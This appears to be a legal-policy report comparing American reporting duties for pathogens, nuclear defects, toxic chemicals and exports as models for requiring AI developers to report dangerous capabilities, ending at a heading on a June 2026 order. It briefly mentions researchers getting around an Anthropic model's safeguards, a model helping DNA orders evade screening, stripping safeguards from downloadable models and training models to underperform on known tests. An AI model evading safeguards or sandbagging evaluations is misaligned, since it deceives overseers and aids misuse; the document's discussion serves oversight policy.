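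The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from compelling a person to incriminate himself. Failing to report is an element of misprision, so a defendant whose report would have exposed his own crimes has a defence. In *United States v. Kuh* (1976), the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of misprision charges for this reason. Section 38B provides a "reasonable excuse" defence but does not specify whether fear of self-incrimination counts.

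The privilege against self-incrimination would be a smaller obstacle to a reporting duty placed on AI companies. The Supreme Court has held since 1906 that corporations do not have it. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the court upheld a law requiring drivers involved in an accident to stop and identify themselves, partly because the law regulated driving in general rather than singling out a group suspected of crime. A duty to report test results would arguably be similar. Discovering that a model can help with a pathogen is generally lawful today, so a truthful report would seldom incriminate anyone.

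That would change if Congress banned the capability. An engineer who had helped build a prohibited model could refuse to report it, because her report could be a confession to a crime with a 20-year maximum sentence. A ban would therefore keep some of the people who know most about the model from reporting it, unless Congress also gave them immunity. The evidence rule in Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would provide part of that protection by keeping a developer's report out of court. But the Supreme Court held in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that, to overcome an individual's privilege against self-incrimination, the government must also give up any use of the leads her statement provides.

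## Dangerous pathogens: select-agent reports and unexpected research results

Unlike misprision, American rules on dangerous pathogens can require a report when nobody else has committed a crime. A laboratory must report certain pathogens that it finds in a sample, loses or lets escape, and a scientist with federal funding must also report some dangerous results. The rules on possession are fairly clear because they rest on a list of organisms. The rules on unexpected results are vaguer, but they are a closer parallel to a duty to report dangerous AI capabilities.

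### How the select-agent rules work

Congress ordered the present rules in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to senators and news organizations. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) administers them with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), which contains the CDC's portion, has 36 entries for agents that threaten people and eight for agents that threaten both people and animals. These include the Ebola and smallpox viruses, the plague bacterium and ricin. The rules also cover modified versions of listed agents and genetic material that can produce an infectious listed virus.

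With a few exemptions, nobody may possess a listed agent without registering. A certificate lasts up to three years and covers particular agents and activities at a single location. The Attorney General's staff vet everyone with access, and the laboratory appoints a "Responsible Official" to ensure it follows the rules.

Three kinds of experiment also need advance approval: giving a listed agent drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control, building DNA that carries genes for the deadliest listed toxins, and making certain hybrids of the 2003 SARS virus and the virus that causes Covid-19.

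The main reporting duties are as follows:

| Event | First notice | Written report |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory identifies a listed agent in a diagnostic sample | Immediately for the most dangerous agents, such as plague and Ebola | Form 4, within 7 days |
| Theft or loss of a listed agent | Immediately, to CDC or APHIS and to law enforcement | Form 3, within 7 days |
| A release that exposes a worker or escapes primary containment | Immediately, to CDC or APHIS | Form 3, within 7 days |

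A hospital laboratory cannot know what is in a patient's sample before testing it, so select-agent rules exempt it from registration if it reports what it finds and destroys or transfers the agent within seven days. An AI law could similarly give a developer some legal protection that lasts only if the developer promptly reports a dangerous capability.

Individual staff must also report, but to their own organization. Anyone with approved access must immediately tell the Responsible Official about a loss, a release, a suspicious person or signs that someone has altered the inventory. The organization then notifies the government. Staff also receive the numbers of two inspector-general hotlines, which they can call anonymously if they don't trust the Responsible Official.

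The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services can impose civil penalties, which the 2002 act capped at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, before adjustments for inflation. Losing registration may hurt a laboratory more, because it must then stop its work with listed agents. Knowingly possessing a listed agent without the required registration is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years.

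### What laboratories report

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and APHIS run, received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. No release caused illness or spread outside a laboratory. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping problems, and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth.

If the duty had begun only when somebody was hurt, as it does for most of the incidents covered by California's SB 53, the program would have received none of those 273 reports. The figures don't show how many releases went unreported. But laboratories have some reason to expect an unreported release to be discovered, because they must keep inventories and inspectors can arrive without warning. The program carried out 196 inspections that year.

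The rules work less well when someone discovers they already have a listed agent. In a 2024 Federal Register proposal, the CDC counted at least 100 cases since 2003 in which an organization found an agent it had not registered. Many of the samples came from studies by people who had since left. Others had obsolete names on their labels or had sat unused since decades before the rules existed. Unregistered possession is itself a violation, so reporting such a find means admitting to one.

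The CDC proposed an explicit duty to report these discoveries immediately. The December 2024 final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (Federal Register), updated the list and left the other proposals for later. According to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), the duty was still a proposal in September 2026, when the CDC invited comments on a new Form 6 for discoveries.

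A forgotten vial of a pathogen resembles a dangerous capability in an unreleased model. In both cases, the owner has had it for some time without knowing, and nobody has stolen or released it. However, an AI developer can report with less legal risk, because having a dangerous model is generally legal.

### Mousepox and bird flu

A laboratory can use the list of select agents to see which organisms are dangerous, but the list is much less useful when an experiment makes an organism dangerous in a new way.

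In the late 1990s, Australian scientists including Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw were trying to control plagues of mice with a contagious contraceptive, a mousepox virus engineered to provoke an immune response against mouse eggs. To strengthen the response, they gave the virus a mouse gene for interleukin-4, a molecule that helps regulate the immune system. Instead, the virus shut down part of the mice's defences, killing mice of a naturally resistant strain and many that the scientists had vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the result suggested that somebody might be able to make a smallpox virus that overcame the vaccine.

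The scientists consulted Australian defence officials and then published the mousepox result in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001. No statute required them to warn anyone. The American rules would not have required a warning either if the work had been done in the United States, because mousepox is not a select agent and the experiment is not one of the three that need advance approval.

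Australia's Gene Technology Act, which its parliament had passed in December 2000, took effect a few months after publication. Under the act, anyone licensed to work on a genetically modified organism must inform the regulator on becoming aware of new information about risks or of "any unintended effects". A licence holder who was reckless about whether such effects existed counts as having been aware of them. The act therefore requires licence holders to report a surprising result before it harms anyone, and they gain little by ignoring signs of one. No comparable rule applies to AI developers, whose reporting deadlines start only when they notice something.

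The second case involved a virus already on the American list. H5N1 bird flu has killed roughly half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier's group altered an H5N1 virus and passed it repeatedly from ferret to ferret. Kawaoka's group combined an H5N1 gene with a human flu virus. Unlike the Australians, both groups set out to study whether the virus could become more transmissible.

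Both groups had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), but no American rule required them to flag a result as dangerous. Fouchier described his result at a conference in September 2011, and both groups sent papers to journals. The government then asked an advisory board on biosecurity to review the manuscripts. In December the board recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments in January 2012, and it lasted about a year. The board reversed its recommendation in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, though it was split over Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

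By the time the board saw the manuscripts, the viruses already existed and the journals had the methods. The researchers had hidden nothing, but the government had never told them which results it wanted reported, or when.

### Reporting as a condition of funding

In March 2012, the US government adopted its first policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that could readily be misused to cause serious harm. Funding agencies had to review projects that involved any of 15 agents and were likely to produce any of seven effects, such as making a vaccine ineffective. A 2014 policy required universities and other institutions to conduct similar reviews. Scientists had to flag relevant work, and an institution had 30 days after its review to notify the funding agency. Mousepox was not among the 15 agents, so neither policy would have covered the Australian result.

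A policy announced in May 2024 covered many more pathogens and required closer scrutiny of work that might create a pandemic threat. It took effect on May 6, 2025, one day after President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen more harmful properties, and called for a new policy within 120 days.

After more than 14 months, the United States Government (2026) adopted its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on July 20, 2026. The policy bars funding for work that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or able to defeat immunity. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) contrasts this approach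 with earlier frameworks, which were based on limited lists of pathogens.

Suppose a scientist with a federal grant adds a gene to an animal virus and finds that the modified virus kills vaccinated animals. If the work could now produce one of the seven outcomes, she must stop, analyze the risks and benefits with her institution's review committee, and inform the funding agency. The policy sets no deadline for this step. But if the work "may meet" the full definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, she must halt it immediately and notify the agency, the committee and a designated official within 24 hours.

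The policy would arguably have covered the mousepox result. It applies to any microorganism that can harm a living thing, and its definition of serious consequences includes an "information hazard", so the danger could be what people learned about smallpox from the experiment.

A scientist or institution that fails "to recognize and report" unexpected dangerous research can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The word "recognize" makes this duty stricter than the AI reporting laws, because a scientist who overlooked the danger could also be penalized. This gives scientists a strong reason to pay attention, but it is harsh when experts disagree about which results are dangerous. A scientist who does report can also lose funding, which must end if the agency agrees that the work meets the definition. The policy has no guarantee of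 leniency for prompt reporting.

Some scientists think the definitions are too loose to follow. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favored tighter oversight, thinks the policy could be either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, sees it as an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. A duty this broad can stop work that few people consider dangerous. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

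These criticisms may weaken once agencies explain the terms. The policy gave them until November 17, 2026 to issue guidance, and gave institutions until January 16, 2027 to set up review committees. The policy's larger weakness is that it works mainly through federal funding. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would need further legislation. Institutions with federal life-sciences funding must report once a year on dangerous work that others fund, but those without such funding are only encouraged to adopt similar oversight.

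### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

On January 13, 2003, Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. The new select-agent rules took effect a few weeks later. The university called the police, and dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, and the FBI arrested him for lying about their disappearance. He later withdrew the statement, saying that investigators had pressured him into it. Nobody has established what happened to the vials.

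Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges against him, including smuggling plague samples, shipping them illegally and defrauding the university over payments from drug companies. In December 2003 a jury convicted him on 47 counts and acquitted him on the other 22, including the charge of lying to the FBI about the vials. Most of the convictions concerned money, but three were for a package of plague samples that he had sent to Tanzania without the proper licence and labelling. He received a two-year prison sentence, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

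Butler's report of missing plague vials started the investigation that uncovered the offenses he went to prison for. The jury did not convict him of losing the vials or of reporting the loss, but a scientist with untidy paperwork could still reasonably conclude that it's safer to say nothing. Before the trial, the heads of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine wrote to the attorney general with a related worry, that the case might discourage scientists from bioterrorism research.

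No one knows whether it reduced later reporting, because compulsory reporting of losses began at about the time of his arrest and there is no earlier period for comparison. The 273 release reports in 2024 show that laboratories still report releases. But organizations filed them under a legal duty two decades later, so they are weak evidence of what a lone scientist does when a vial goes missing. The nine reports of losses could mean either that laboratories lose very little or that they report only some of what they lose.

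The case does show a limit of narrow immunity, such as the evidence rule in Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act. A rule that only kept his report out of court might not have helped Butler much, because the contracts and shipping records existed whether or not he reported the vials. Such a rule cannot reassure someone who fears what else investigators will find.

### What an AI list would contain

An AI equivalent of the select-agent list could name either models or capabilities. Naming models would be simple, but the list would need a new entry with each release, and a regulator would first have to know what the model could do. Naming capabilities would be more useful. One entry might be "gives a novice effective help in obtaining or growing a select agent", which would rely on the existing pathogen list. Help with a pathogen missing from that list, such as a modified mousepox virus, would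 not count.

Capabilities are harder to list than organisms. A laboratory can usually test whether a vial contains plague, but whether a model can help a novice depends on the novice, the prompts, the available tools and how much help counts as effective. Researchers disagreed about how to interpret the results of Active Site's trial of novices. Dangerous capabilities may also come from combining ordinary ones, much as the Australian researchers combined a mouse virus with a mouse gene.

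Safeguards complicate matters further, because SecureBio found that variants of the same model can refuse very different shares of dangerous requests. The select-agent rules offer a partial answer. The government can exclude a weakened strain from the list, and the rules apply again if someone restores its virulence. A regulator could similarly exclude a model with strong safeguards until somebody removed them. That might work for a model on a company's own servers, but anyone could privately remove the safeguards from a downloadable model.

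A list can also go out of date. The CDC asked for comments on its latest full revision in 2020, and the changes took effect in January 2025. The agency can act faster when it sees a specific danger, as it did when it added the SARS hybrids in November 2021. But AI developers release new models every few months, so a list revised at the usual pace would miss several generations of them.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a reporting duty that doesn't depend on a list. Drawing on the rules for select agents, nuclear power and aviation, he proposes that a developer write a "national security case" before releasing a model, arguing with evidence that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Anything that weakened a claim in that document would be an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. For example,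 if a developer had claimed that its model could not help a novice find and exploit software flaws, it would have to report a test showing that the model could, even if nobody had misused it.

This would catch surprises that legislators had not thought to list. The trigger would be fairly clear, because the developer would have written down in advance what it believed. But a company could reduce its duty by claiming less. If it conceded that a model had dangerous knowledge and relied on safeguards to contain it, finding more of that knowledge might not weaken any of its claims. A government office would have to review the documents for this. Ortega's proposal also covers only publicly released models.

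A short list combined with Ortega's approach would probably work better than either alone. The list would give developers certainty about the dangers everyone already recognizes, and the written claims would cover some of the others.

### The test case under pathogen law

The company in the test case has no pathogen, so it has nothing to register or report under the select-agent rules. Those rules cover genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but not a genetic sequence that exists only as data on a computer.

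The July 2026 policy does not cover the finding either. It prohibits purely computational research only if a foreign entity of concern is involved, though it does apply to a plan to make a dangerous organism designed on a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to have a new group of officials monitor AI in biology instead of banning funding for it. The engineer and the evaluation firm have no duty to tell that group what they found.

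The unaffiliated researcher is free to report the downloadable model or say nothing. But if she wanted to prove her finding by growing the listed pathogen from the model's instructions, she would need to register first. If she succeeded without a registration certificate, she could be guilty of a crime.

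## Nuclear and chemical law: duties triggered by a discovery

The select-agent rules depend on a list of organisms, and the July 2026 research policy depends mainly on federal funding. Three older American statutes depend on neither and require private parties to tell the government about nuclear inventions, faulty parts in nuclear plants, and evidence that a chemical is dangerous, even if nobody has been hurt. The chemical law is the best template for a duty to report AI capabilities, but its history shows how much companies can withhold despite such a duty.

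### Nuclear inventions

Section 151(c) of the Atomic Energy Act applies to anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using atomic energy or "special nuclear material", meaning plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. According to PolicyRisk's *Inventions Relating to Atomic Weapons, and Filing of Reports*, the inventor must send the government a full report within 180 days of learning that the invention has such a use. Congress extended the limit from 90 days in 1961, according to notes published by OpenJurist. The reports originally went to the Atomic Energy Commission, which no longer exists, and the Department of Energy now handles such inventions.

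The trigger is usefulness rather than danger, so a better reactor fuel counts as much as an easier route to a bomb.

An inventor who applies for a patent within the 180 days does not have to file a report. The government can still learn of the invention, because the Patent Office must give the department access to such applications. Under patent secrecy law, the Commissioner of Patents must then order the invention kept secret if an agency concludes that publication might harm national security, according to PolicyRisk's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Withholding of Patent*. The government keeps filed reports confidential, with limited exceptions (FindLaw's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports* reproduces the provision).

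Under the Atomic Energy Act, a willful violation of the duty to report can bring up to two years in prison. An inventor who has reported, and has no other right to payment, can ask the government for an award. It is hard to tell whether the penalty or the award works, because the reports are confidential and there is no well-known prosecution for failing to file one.

An engineer who used an AI model to devise a new way of enriching uranium might have to report the method. That would depend on whether she had "made" the discovery or, since a model is not a person, nobody had. A model that only explains known methods has not produced an invention. A prosecutor could still argue that the finding that a model can help enrich uranium is itself a useful "discovery". But the reporting duty is in the part of the act on patents, so a court would probably read "discovery" to mean something closer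 to an invention.

### Officers who must report defects

Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 places a reporting duty on individuals. eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* contains the implementing regulations, known as Part 21. They apply to each director and "responsible officer" of a firm that builds, owns, operates or supplies parts for a facility licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). These individuals must notify the NRC, even if nothing has failed yet, when they obtain information that reasonably indicates either a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard or a breach of the rules related to such a hazard.

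Suppose a valve maker finishes documenting a suspected flaw on Monday, March 2, 2026. Its deadlines would be as follows:

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Staff evaluate whether the flaw could create a substantial safety hazard | 60 days from discovery | May 1 |
| The firm tells a director or responsible officer | 5 working days after the evaluation | May 8 |
| The officer ensures that the NRC receives a first notice | 2 days after learning of the defect | May 10 |
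| The officer ensures that the NRC receives a written report | 30 days after learning of the defect | June 7 |

If the staff cannot finish the evaluation by May 1, the firm must send the NRC an interim report by that date. A supplier that lacks the expertise to evaluate a flaw must tell its customers within five working days of realizing this, so that they can evaluate the flaw. According to the eCFR, the officer does not have to notify the NRC if he actually knows that it has already received written notice of the defect.

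An officer who knowingly fails to notify the NRC is personally liable for a statutory civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation. Each day of a continuing violation is a separate violation. NRC's *Reporting of Defects + Noncompliance Revised Supporting Statement* estimates that about 2,000 licensees, vendors and fuel facilities are covered, but that only 355 of them will submit a report or keep records during the period it examines.

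This division of labor would suit an AI company. Engineers would evaluate a worrying result without risking a penalty for misjudging it, and a senior person could not claim that reporting was somebody else's job. The five-day step makes it harder for staff to protect an executive by not telling him about a problem. But the 60 days start only when someone finishes documenting the problem, so a firm can gain time by documenting it slowly.

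Part 21 also relies on technical specifications, since a flaw in a nuclear part is a departure from them. AI developers mostly lack such specifications, but Ortega's proposal that they state in advance why their models are safe would provide a rough equivalent.

### Evidence of a substantial risk

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, partly because manufacturers had been slow to disclose what they knew. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers. Under section 8(e) of the act, anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) any information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. They don't have to report information they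 actually know the EPA already has.

A company may have to report before it concludes that a chemical poses a substantial risk. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that reasonable support for a conclusion usually comes before the conclusion. A company should consider how serious an effect is and how likely it is to occur, and it needs less evidence of exposure when the effect is more serious. A statistically significant increase in tumors in an animal study is enough to consider reporting at once, without first weighing the result against all the other evidence. The company should not consider the chemical's economic benefits. It also cannot use a belief that nobody is exposed to dismiss serious effects found during research and development.

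EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 days, but requires a telephone call as soon as a company knows of an emergency. The law does not require anyone to run tests or search for information. But EPA counts as "known" whatever a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to know, and does not accept negligence or deliberate avoidance as an excuse. This is close to the standard that the California court applied to therapists in Tarasoff. *TSCA and the Future of Chemical Regulation* (Bergeson, Campbell and Rothenberg, 2000) says that civil penalties do not depend on intent.

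The duty extends to officers and employees who can appreciate the significance of what they know. EPA's policy lets a company relieve them of this duty by setting up an internal reporting procedure, under which the company must tell them whether it passed their information on to EPA.

EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* gives an average of 552 reports a year from 2022 to 2024, sent by about 35 companies. Each report takes roughly 50 hours and costs about $5,000, which would be trivial for a leading AI developer.

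The duty has sometimes worked as Congress intended. In the late 1990s, EPA learned from companies' notices about PFOS, a chemical used in stain repellents that harmed laboratory animals and had spread through people and wildlife worldwide. Auer and colleagues report that its American manufacturer agreed to stop making it, and that EPA then restricted about 270 related chemicals.

### DuPont's twenty-year delay

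PFOA is a related chemical that DuPont had used since 1951 at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia, in connection with Teflon. In 1981 the company obtained data from pregnant workers and their babies showing that PFOA crossed the placenta. By 1987 it understood that drinking water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed.

EPA learned of the 1981 data on March 6, 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained it while suing DuPont. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (Nakayama, 2005), a memo by EPA's head of enforcement, states that the agency had asked DuPont in 1997 for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont's reply did not mention the workers.

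EPA eventually alleged eight violations, seven of them under section 8(e). For the 1981 data alone, it calculated the theoretical maximum penalty by counting each day of silence:

- 5,709 days at $25,000 = $142,725,000
- 1,495 days at $27,500 = $41,112,500
- Total: $183,837,500

DuPont settled all eight allegations in December 2005 for a penalty of $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million for research and school science programs. ENR reported that DuPont admitted no liability. The penalty was the largest EPA had ever obtained through its own administrative process, but even if all of it is counted against the allegation about the 1981 data, it comes to only about $1,400 for each day DuPont withheld them.

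Nakayama attributes the gap to the risk of losing in court. If a judge had found that DuPont's silence did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the agency's policy would have cut the maximum penalty for the 1981 data to about $6.1 million. If a five-year time limit had applied, the maximum would have been about $16.6 million. DuPont was also ready to argue that it had already reported similar results in animals, and that the human data merely confirmed them without proving a substantial risk.

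An AI developer accused of hiding a capability would probably make the same argument, that its test only confirmed what everyone already suspected. Section 8(e) sets a low threshold for reporting, but a company can still dispute how important its evidence was when the penalty is set. A fixed daily penalty with no discount for less important information would limit this argument, though it could be harsh on a company that made an honest mistake.

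Nakayama expected the settlement to deter others and said EPA had received significantly more reports since filing its first complaint in 2004. He was defending his own agency's settlement and gave no figures, but the claim is plausible.

### What the amnesty brought in

DuPont had already passed up a chance to disclose the 1981 data cheaply. In February 1991, after several enforcement cases suggested that companies were misreading section 8(e), EPA offered a limited amnesty to companies that agreed to search their files. Participants paid $15,000 for each unreported study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. EPA warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not join.

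According to EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*, 123 companies participated in the amnesty and made about 10,500 submissions. EPA received 19,250 initial notices in total from 1977 to November 2013, so the amnesty brought in more of them than the ordinary duty did in almost 37 years.

The program leaves little doubt that withholding was widespread, but the number of reports companies illegally withheld is uncertain. Participants agreed to treat all 10,500 submissions as violations, but no court examined them. The cap also encouraged companies to submit doubtful studies, because at $6,000 each, a company reached $1 million with its 167th study and could send the rest for free. On the other hand, companies that did not take part may have had more to report, and DuPont took part without submitting the 1981 data.

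Some companies blamed EPA, claiming that it had changed its interpretation of section 8(e), which it denied, and that high penalties discouraged them from auditing old studies. The second complaint has some support. EPA later limited Hewlett-Packard's total liability for an audit to $600,000, and the company submitted nine section 8(e) reports. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, each report could have led to a million-dollar case without that limit.

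However, amnesties need careful drafting. EPA amended the terms of its program over five years, and the judge in the DuPont case had "great difficulty making sense" of them. This uncertainty weakened EPA's case over contaminated drinking water, and the agency agreed to calculate penalties for only part of the period.

### A similar trigger for AI models

Section 8(e) could be adapted for AI as follows:

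> A company that trains, modifies or distributes a general-purpose AI model must immediately notify the designated agency if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the model presents a substantial risk of severe harm, whether through misuse or loss of control. It need not do so if it knows the agency already has this information.

None of the three existing statutes requires anyone in the test case to report, because a model is neither a chemical nor a nuclear part, and help with a pathogen does not involve nuclear material. Under the adapted rule, the company would have to report that its model can give a novice effective help with a listed pathogen. It could not wait until release, just as a chemical company must report birth defects in animals even if the product is still in development. It also could not weigh the danger against the model's value to medicine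 when deciding whether to report.

If the agency copied EPA's policy on employees, the engineer would have to report too, unless the company had a proper internal procedure. The evaluation firm would have no duty, since it neither trains nor distributes models, but the company's duty would begin when the firm delivered its results. The unaffiliated researcher would have no duty either. But if she told a platform that hosts the downloadable model, the platform would have to notify the agency, because it distributes the model.

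GPT-6.2 Astra is a harder case. Under EPA's reasoning, the model's high virology score would probably be reportable because a pandemic is so serious. The same goes for the finding that the early variant would help get dangerous DNA orders past screening. OpenAI could not dismiss either result by citing Active Site's trial of novices, and fixing the early variant would not cancel a duty that had already arisen.

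The rule would also have applied before the Hugging Face breach if OpenAI had test results showing that its models could break into well-defended networks by themselves. California's law arguably did not require a report even after the breach. The rule would not require a report on the six models' answers to a harmless question about clinical samples.

The rule would be unlikely to overwhelm the agency with reports, because there are few leading developers. If twelve of them each reported ten models a year, the agency would receive 120 reports a year, less than a quarter of the number EPA receives under section 8(e). The agency could reduce the number by exempting models no more capable than one already reported.

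### Where the comparison with chemicals is weak

Toxicologists largely agree on what counts as evidence. They have standard animal studies with control groups, so a laboratory can tell when tumors have increased significantly. Researchers have no equally settled test of whether a model helps novices, and Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much the answer can depend on which participants one counts. Even in toxicology, a tumor in a rat does not prove that a chemical causes cancer in people. EPA told companies to consider reporting certain results even while that doubt remained, and an AI agency could publish a similar list of test results.

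Such a list would be easier to evade, though, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test. A chemical company cannot do the same with a chemical tested on rats. The list could also go out of date, like the select-agent list. EPA has not updated its main section 8(e) guidance in more than 20 years, and the chemical company 3M recently told the agency that parts of it were confusing or outdated. EPA planned to publish a draft replacement in 2026.

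Another difficulty is that the same AI capability can be both useful and dangerous. The tumors a chemical causes are separate from its usefulness, but a model's knowledge of virology can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. Almost any substantial improvement in a model's biology capabilities could therefore be reportable. This is tolerable if a report does not by itself restrict the model, and EPA likewise often takes no immediate regulatory action on the notices it receives. Section 151(c) goes further and requires reports of useful nuclear inventions whether or not they are dangerous.

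The nuclear law is also a better guide to confidentiality than the chemical law. EPA automatically publishes chemical notices that contain no confidential business information, which helps workers and neighbors protect themselves. But if an AI agency published a notice that a particular downloadable model gives good advice about a particular pathogen, attackers would know which model to get. Secrecy can also protect companies from embarrassment, though. The Intercept (2021) reported that EPA had stopped posting substantial-risk reports during the first Trump administration, and that close observers suspected industry pressure. An AI agency could keep the technical details secret while publishing the number of reports and what it did about them.

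Findings about AI also go out of date much faster. PFOA levels in the human body take more than four years to fall by half, and DuPont's 1981 data was still important to EPA twenty years later, whereas AI developers soon replace their models. EPA's 30-day limit is longer than the 22 days SecureBio had before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, and the valve maker in the Part 21 example could take 69 days to give its first notice of a defect. An AI rule would need a limit of a few days, which would be practical if the initial notice were short, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

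The agency would also have to read the reports quickly. EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 section 8(e) submissions, which had been growing for four years. It flagged 920 of them as high interest. If an AI agency took four years to review its reports, developers would have replaced most of the models in them by then, although people could still be using the downloadable ones.

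## Export controls and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Export law, unlike the nuclear and chemical statutes, mainly governs who may receive a sensitive item and whether the sender needs permission. A developer can discover that its model is dangerous without transferring anything, so export law seldom requires it to report the discovery. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to take both models offline for 18 days.

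### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover most ordinary goods, software and technology, as well as "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department has separate rules for weapons and related services and data.

An export can be either sending an item out of the country or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, according to *§ 734.13 Export* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs the dual-use rules. The second kind, called a "deemed export", can happen in conversation. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples.

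Suppose a company in Boston briefs an engineer who has a work visa. She is a Canadian citizen who used to be an Iranian citizen. Under the Commerce rules, the briefing is an export to Canada, her most recent country of citizenship, while under the State Department's rules it is an export to both Canada and Iran.

Most exports do not need a licence. That depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

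### Disclosing one's own violation

Voluntary self-disclosure means telling an agency about one's own violation in return for a lighter penalty. The State Department "strongly encourages" it, according to a regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.19*, and counts a failure to report against the violator. In cases the Commerce Department considers egregious, the starting point for a civil penalty is up to the legal maximum, or up to half of that if the company disclosed the violation voluntarily. Since 2024, Commerce's guidelines have also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

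Suppose a US chip designer sends restricted design files to a contractor in Shanghai under a contract worth $400,000. An audit later finds that nobody applied for a licence, although an employee had warned a manager that the company needed one. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If Commerce counts a single violation, the maximum here is $800,000. In an egregious case, the starting point for the penalty would be up to $800,000 if the company did not disclose the violation and up to $400,000 if it did.

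On those figures alone, silence is cheaper if the company thinks its chance of being caught is below 50%. At 20%, the expected penalty is $160,000 for silence and $400,000 for disclosure. But Commerce might count each batch of files as a separate violation, and it can take away a company's right to export. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The employee who gave the warning might also report the violation.

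If the company discloses a violation, it will have to explain it in some detail. SIU's *Handling Export Violations and Taking Corrective Actions*, a university procedure, lists details the explanation may include, such as the items, dates and countries involved, the citizenship of the people involved, why the violation happened and what the organization has done about it.

The company only has to decide whether it broke a rule by sending the chip designs, not whether the designs were dangerous. A developer that learns its model can help someone grow a pathogen has no violation to disclose. A similar discount for reporting capabilities would also have less effect, because an agency is unlikely to discover on its own what an unreleased model can do.

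### Reporting other people's deals

The State Department's arms regulations also include a compulsory reporting rule. Under section 126.1(e)(2) of *Part 126—General Policies and Provisions*, anyone who "knows or has reason to know" of a proposed or actual transfer of weapons, or of related services or data, to an embargoed country must "immediately inform" the department. The embargoed countries include China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

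This strict reporting duty binds individual employees as well as companies, covers deals that have not yet happened, and applies to people who should have known about a deal. Unlike misprision, it does not require concealment. But it applies only when there is a proposed or actual transaction. An engineer who learns that a colleague has offered a missile-guidance system to a Chinese buyer must report the offer, but one who finds that a general-purpose model could help design such a system need not report that, because nobody has proposed to transfer a weapon.

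A less prominent Commerce rule comes closer to requiring developers to report a dangerous capability they discover. Anyone who has made a statement to the department in an export document or an investigation must correct it in writing immediately after receiving information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to know that a material fact has changed (Chan Robles' *Title 15* reproduces the text). If a developer had told Commerce that its model could not help a novice with a pathogen, and a later test showed that it could, the developer would arguably have to report the result. As with Ortega's similar proposal on written safety claims, a company could limit this duty by claiming less.

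### The order and its withdrawal

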